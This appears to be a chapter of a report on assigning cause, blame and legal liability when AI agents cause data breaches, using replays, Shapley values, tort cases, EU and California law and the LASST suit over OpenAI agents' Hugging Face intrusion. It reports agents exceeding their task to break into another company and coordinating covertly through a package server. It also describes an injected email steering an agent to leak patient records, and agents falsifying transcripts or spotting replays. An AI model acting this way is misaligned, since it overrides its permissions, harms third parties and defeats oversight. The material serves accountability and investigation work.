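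A removal test is harder to use when agents are dishonest, but one agent deceiving another does not by itself make the test fail. If one agent tricks another into publishing the list, removing the deceiver also removes the trick, which prevents the leak. The test then identifies both agents as causes, because the leak needed both. Their transcripts may show which one was deceived.

The objection is stronger against methods that compare an agent's action with its own usual behaviour. Shah's software does this when it lets the same model choose again from the same context. Suppose an agent instructed to leak data does so in 99 of 100 new attempts. Choosing again reduces the chance of a leak by only 0.01. If an honest agent leaks the data through a slip that recurs in 5 of 100 attempts, choosing again reduces the chance by 0.95. The method would therefore assign a much larger effect to the accident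 than to the deliberate act. Shah's software can also force a different action or substitute another model, and an investigator who suspects dishonesty should use those options instead.

A dishonest agent can also interfere with the evidence, for example by falsifying the transcript that a replay starts from. Keeping records outside the agents' control reduces that risk. An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a replay. It can't tell the difference if the replay gives it exactly the same context as before, but a missing agent or an unfamiliar tool response could reveal the test.

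Schroeder de Witt suggests combining behavioural logs and cryptographic records with causal methods that can find the smallest set of agents responsible for a breach. Halpern's requirement that a cause contain nothing superfluous defines such a set, but more than one set may meet it. With a finder and two users, the finder alone meets the requirement, and so do the two users together. An inquiry that stopped at the first set it found would therefore miss either the finder or both users.

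## Deciding who answers for the breach

The causal tests identify the clinic's reminder, records and website agents as causes of the leak. The agents cannot pay compensation or answer to a court, so the inquiry has to turn to people and companies.

Causing a harm does not by itself make someone responsible or liable for it. A person is responsible if others can fairly blame them for the harm, which depends mostly on what they knew and what they could have done. A courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb is a cause of the explosion but not responsible for it. A person or company is liable if the law imposes a remedy, such as compensation or a court order. An employer may be liable when an employee drives carelessly on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

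HANSARD would also separate these findings. Sardianos and colleagues use "responsibility" for an agent's Shapley value, which measures contribution, not blame. They reserve "accountability" for the people and organisations the agents acted for, and weigh it by who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Blaming the person at the top may punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming everyone equally ignores the differences between them.

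Thompson proposed judging each official separately. Officials are responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and they have no good excuse, such as unavoidable ignorance or compulsion. Others' involvement does not by itself reduce anyone's responsibility. At the clinic, the contractor can't excuse a badly placed folder by pointing out that the clinic bought a weak filter.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the actions of a machine that learns. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do, and the maker of a learning machine may be unable to do either.

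The usual reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without predicting the exact event. A dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing whom it will bite. Someone who deploys an unpredictable machine has also made a choice that others can judge. In July, nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the route the agents took into Hugging Face. But two weeks earlier, a monitor had flagged agents using the package server as a message board, so unplanned coordination was already a known possibility.

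This reply works less well when no single party could have prevented the harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) defines a responsibility gap as a course of events in which no participant ever had a way to avoid the harm alone. Its example is three factories that dump pollutant into lakes. According to the paper, simultaneous decisions are probably the worst arrangement for holding individuals responsible.

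The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose three companies can each connect an agent to a shared folder, and any two connections cause a leak. If they all decide at once, none can guarantee safety, because the other two might both connect. If they decide in turn and only one of the first two connects, the third can prevent the leak by staying out. But if the first two both connect, the leak occurs and nobody had a sure way to prevent it, because if the second had held back, the third might have connected instead.

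An organisation can close this gap by giving one party the power to veto the whole arrangement. That party is then responsible for using the veto sensibly, provided it can see what the others have done.

### Planned and unplanned breaches

Who could foresee the breach, who had control and who benefited all differ depending on whether a person planned the joint bypass or the agents started to coordinate unexpectedly. Benefit is a reason to make a party bear some of the cost, though it does not prove fault. Otherwise, a company that keeps the profits from a risky activity would leave the losses to strangers.

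| Party | Planned division of a harmful task | Coordination nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Foresaw the harm, could stop at any time and expected to gain | Chose the task and permissions, could stop the run and gains from the work; foresight depends on earlier warnings |
| Model developer | Could foresee misuse in general but perhaps not this plan; could act once it noticed; earned fees | May know from testing that its agents tend to coordinate; could change their training; earns fees |
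| User | Often the same person as the operator | Usually knew least and had little control; received the service |
| Tool supplier | Sold an ordinary tool, often with no reason for suspicion | May know that agents can exchange messages through the tool; could restrict this; earned fees |

In a planned attack such as GTG-1002, most of the blame belongs to the people who divided the task, and hiding the plan from an agent does not excuse them. The developer's responsibility depends on whether its safeguards were reasonable and how quickly it acted on warnings.

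Unplanned coordination spreads these factors more widely, but the July intrusion is comparatively simple. OpenAI developed and hosted the models, ran the agents, and ran the package server they used to communicate. No outside user had given the agents the task. If a hospital had instead bought the agents from one company, run them on another's model and connected them to a third company's message service, each party might have known about a different part of the danger. An investigator would then need to find out what they had told one another.

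### Calculating shares of responsibility

Hu and colleagues try to turn such judgements into a calculation. They start with each party's causal contribution, κ, and multiply it by 1 if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm or by 0 if not. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonably informed party in that role should have anticipated, so a company cannot escape responsibility by failing to run safety tests.

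Each party's share, ρ, must be proportional to the result, and every party with a real and foreseeable contribution must receive some share. The shares and an institutional remainder must add up to 1:

sum of all parties' ρ + ρ(institutions) = 1

The remainder belongs to bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes but failed to do so.

Suppose the contractor's causal contribution to the clinic's leak is 0.8, and the clinic's and the model developer's are each 0.4. If only the contractor and the clinic could have foreseen the leak, the contractor's share must be twice the clinic's, and the developer's is zero. Shares of 60% and 30% meet these conditions and leave 10% for institutions, but shares of 40% and 20% also meet them and leave 40%. Hu and colleagues define the remainder as whatever the individual shares leave, so the equation cannot determine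 how large those shares should be, and someone has to decide that separately.

The responsibility tensor extends this to different aspects of responsibility, such as law, standards or professional conduct. It is a table whose three dimensions are party, harm and aspect. Each aspect has a weight, and a party's overall share is the weighted sum of its entries. If standards have a weight of 0.6 and practice has a weight of 0.4, a party with entries of 0.5 and 0.25 has a share of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

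Hu and colleagues apply the tensor to an agent working in WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents. A monitor groups the agent's actions into states and estimates how likely each state is to precede a failure. One warning state, a badly aimed search query, had a risk score of 0.510 and typically appeared a quarter of the way through a run. Another, in which the agent left for an outside search engine, had a score of 0.434 and typically appeared about 40% of the way through.

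They attribute the bad query to the developer of the agent's search skill, who failed to specify what it should retrieve. They link the outside search to the platform operator's failure to restrict navigation, and hold the agent's developer responsible for not testing the combination. They give the user a negligible share of the responsibility unless the user had authorised the risk or received a warning, and assign the rest to institutions.

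This shows how an investigator might move from an event to a list of responsible parties, but it does not show that the calculation works. Hu and colleagues give no numerical share for any party. The risk scores predict failure but don't test whether the search query caused it. The actions themselves also don't establish that the operator had a duty to block outside searches. Hu and colleagues accept that people must make such judgements and choose the weights. They argue that writing the weights down at least lets others see and dispute the value judgements behind a result.

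Any such formula may also conflict with ordinary ideas of responsibility. *Responsibility in multi-agent sequential decision-making* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements with formal models of causal attribution and, according to Sardianos and colleagues, found that no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements. HANSARD would therefore supply evidence and measures but no verdict.

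One possible reason for the mismatch is that people consider more than an action's direct effect. Experiments on groups have found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, and even more if they knew of their potential impact. A Shapley value reflects an agent's influence if removing that agent changes what the others do, but it doesn't reflect what the agent knew.

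In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged scenarios closer to the July intrusion, in which a person set a harmless goal and an AI used illegal means to achieve it. The paper aims to describe how people assign causation, which may influence legal decisions, not how they should assign it. A formula that disagrees with most people is therefore not necessarily wrong, but an investigator who presents its output to a jury should expect to defend it.

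### When the law cannot separate the wrongdoers

Courts have long dealt with harms caused by several people whose shares nobody can determine. Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer is liable for all of an indivisible harm. If the clinic and its contractor both carelessly contributed to a loss of $100,000, a patient could recover the full amount from either one, which could then seek a contribution from the other. This protects the patient if the contractor is bankrupt, but the clinic may end up paying more than its share.

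Many places limit the rule. In California, a defendant in a case based on fault generally pays only its own share of the damages for non-economic losses, such as distress. Distress may be most of the harm from a leak of medical records, so a California court would still need some way to divide those damages among the defendants.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in Charles Summers's direction, and shot from one of their guns hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, so each was liable unless he could show that he had not caused the injury.

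*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended this approach to a much larger group. Judith Sindell alleged that a drug her mother took during pregnancy had given her tumours. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not identify the one responsible. The same court allowed her to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

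These rules fit agents unequally well:

| Rule | Many agents under one operator | Agents under several operators |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Not needed to choose between agents | Fits if each operator's fault contributed to one indivisible harm |
| *Summers v. Tice* | Not needed to choose between agents | Fits a small group if every operator was careless and one of them caused the harm |
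| *Sindell* | Not needed to choose between agents | Might fit many similar harms from interchangeable agents |

When one operator runs all the agents, a claimant seeking compensation doesn't have to know which agent did what, but still has to show that the operator was at fault or that some other rule makes it liable. The agents' individual roles can be evidence of what the operator should have noticed, but redundancy among the agents doesn't create a second defendant.

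Which agent caused the breach matters when the agents have different operators. Suppose two companies carelessly give their agents access to the clinic's records, and one of the agents copies them, but the logs don't show which one. This closely resembles *Summers*, and a court might shift the burden of proof to the companies. Shifting the burden would also give operators a reason to keep reliable logs, since a company that could prove its agent didn't copy the records would escape liability.

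The same reasoning is harder to defend with forty operators. If each is equally likely to have caused the leak, the chance that any particular one did is only 2.5%. The reasoning fails altogether against an operator that took proper care, because both hunters in *Summers* had been negligent.

Market share liability worked in *Sindell* because every maker's version of the drug carried the same risk. A company with 20% of the market that pays 20% of each of 1,000 equal claims pays for about 200 injuries, which is roughly the number its own pills caused. With a single breach, errors in each operator's share can't average out across many claims. An operator might have run 60% of the agents without giving any of them access to the stolen data, so its share of the agents would be a poor measure of its contribution. The approach makes more sense for thousands of small frauds by agents with the same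 model, tools and instructions, provided someone can establish how many agents each operator ran.

### Current law in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring and critical infrastructure, to log events automatically (Article 12) and to allow effective human oversight (Article 14). Operators must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The company that puts such a system on the market must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the company learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

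Under the Act, these duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those built into certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Even under the original timetable, they would not have applied during the July intrusion. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system or model goes on the market.

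Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties, including reporting serious incidents. It is less clear how these duties apply when an unreleased model causes harm during an internal test.

Sardianos and colleagues point out that the logging duties assume an operator controls its own records, so these duties do not solve the problem of evidence scattered across several companies.

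The EU also considered making such cases easier to prove. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output unless the defendant disproved it. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, and the official notice appeared in October 2025.

The new Product Liability Directive covers some of the same issues for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts must also presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant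 can rebut these presumptions.

When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. A company also cannot reduce its liability to the victim just because a third party, such as a stranger who exploited a flaw in an agent, contributed to the damage. However, only individuals can claim compensation, so Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover its own losses. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. The clinic's patients could not claim for the loss of privacy alone, although a patient who suffered a medically recognised psychological illness might have a case.

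Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A company therefore cannot use the responsibility gap as an excuse, but the law does not make it automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault, so a claimant still needs most of the evidence that an attribution provides.

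### Legal action over the Hugging Face intrusion

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to access them. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. LASST does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

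LASST cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it still has to meet the "knowingly" requirement. Many of the agents recognised that they were acting outside their task. Courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's, but it is unclear whether they would do the same for an AI agent. LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

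That allegation makes the earlier warnings important. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's case as a claim that OpenAI failed to rein in agents it knew were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI's account of the June warning supports part of this, but does not establish that anybody knew the agents would attack another company. Constantin reports that the complaint also lists a May attack on the software repository RubyGems, but this came to light after July. To use it as evidence of foresight, LASST would have to show what OpenAI knew at the time.

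Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST brings the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the intrusion. If the court rejects that argument, it may never decide who answers for the agents.

Public authorities face fewer obstacles of this kind and can demand evidence that outsiders cannot see. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). Alabama's attorney general then announced an investigation in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI questions about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI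 Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. The state sued the company in November. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California, like LASST, wants the court to order changes at OpenAI.

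### How much evidence it takes to name someone

An investigator can harm an innocent company by naming it too early. Sardianos and colleagues therefore sort findings into four levels of evidence and limit what an investigator may claim at each. The clinic illustrates the difference:

| Level | Evidence | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the record | A hypothesis to investigate | "A hidden instruction may have led to the leak." |
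| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nobody altered or removed entries | A description of what the system recorded, and advice on repairs | "The reminder agent received the email at 8:41 and requested the list at 8:43." |
| E2 | E1 plus replay results, with their margin of error and the limits of the search | A claim about causation | "Removing the email prevented the leak in 18 of 20 replays." |
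| E3 | E2 plus confirmation by independent witnesses in separately controlled systems | A claim that names a person or organisation | "The contractor's agents caused the leak." |

Suppose the only sealed record comes from the contractor's system and shows that the reminder agent read the email, requested the patient list and passed it on. An investigator with this E1 evidence can recommend that the clinic close the shared folder, but cannot conclude that the email caused the request, because the agent might have asked for the list anyway.

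The investigator then runs the replays. The leak occurs every time with the email present, and removing the email prevents it in 18 of 20 runs, so the estimated effect is 0.9, with a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.97. This supports a causal claim, but the investigator still cannot name the contractor, because all the evidence comes from one company's system. The report could read: "An instruction in an outside email caused an agent to request the patient list. The evidence does not establish which organisation is accountable." Matching records from the model provider and the clinic could raise the finding to E3, but they still might not show who wrote the email.

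Sardianos and colleagues expect E1 to be the most common level because it takes the fewest resources. They warn that using E1 to name a party leads investigators to "high-confidence misattributions".

The highest level a finding can reach also depends on the operator's preparation. At readiness level L0, the operator has no sealed recording, and every finding stays at E0. L1 requires sealed recording of listed channels, material for replays and thresholds set in advance, which make E1 and E2 possible. L2 adds standing agreements to combine evidence from separately controlled systems, which E3 requires. An operator cannot raise its readiness level after an incident, however thorough the investigation.

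The July intrusion suggests that these rules are too rigid. None of the evidence came from a system like HANSARD, so a strict reading would put every finding at E0, including the finding that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Yet the private records of two companies matched and OpenAI accepted that its agents were involved, so nobody had to rerun the attack to establish whose agents they were. But E3 requires causal evidence before an investigator can name anyone, because Sardianos and colleagues use a single scale for who ran the agents and who is accountable for the harm.

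Caution is better suited to claims about individual agents than to naming the operator. OpenAI's transcripts had gaps and some false entries, and no published replay has tested which agents the attack depended on. An investigator could reasonably name OpenAI as the operator while treating the causal role of a particular agent, such as CURRENT, as a hypothesis.

Courts do not have to follow this scale either. In an ordinary civil case in the US, a claimant generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and can use emails and witness testimony as well as technical records. A court might therefore hold an operator liable on evidence that HANSARD would place at E1 or below, for instance if an employee testified that managers had ignored a warning.
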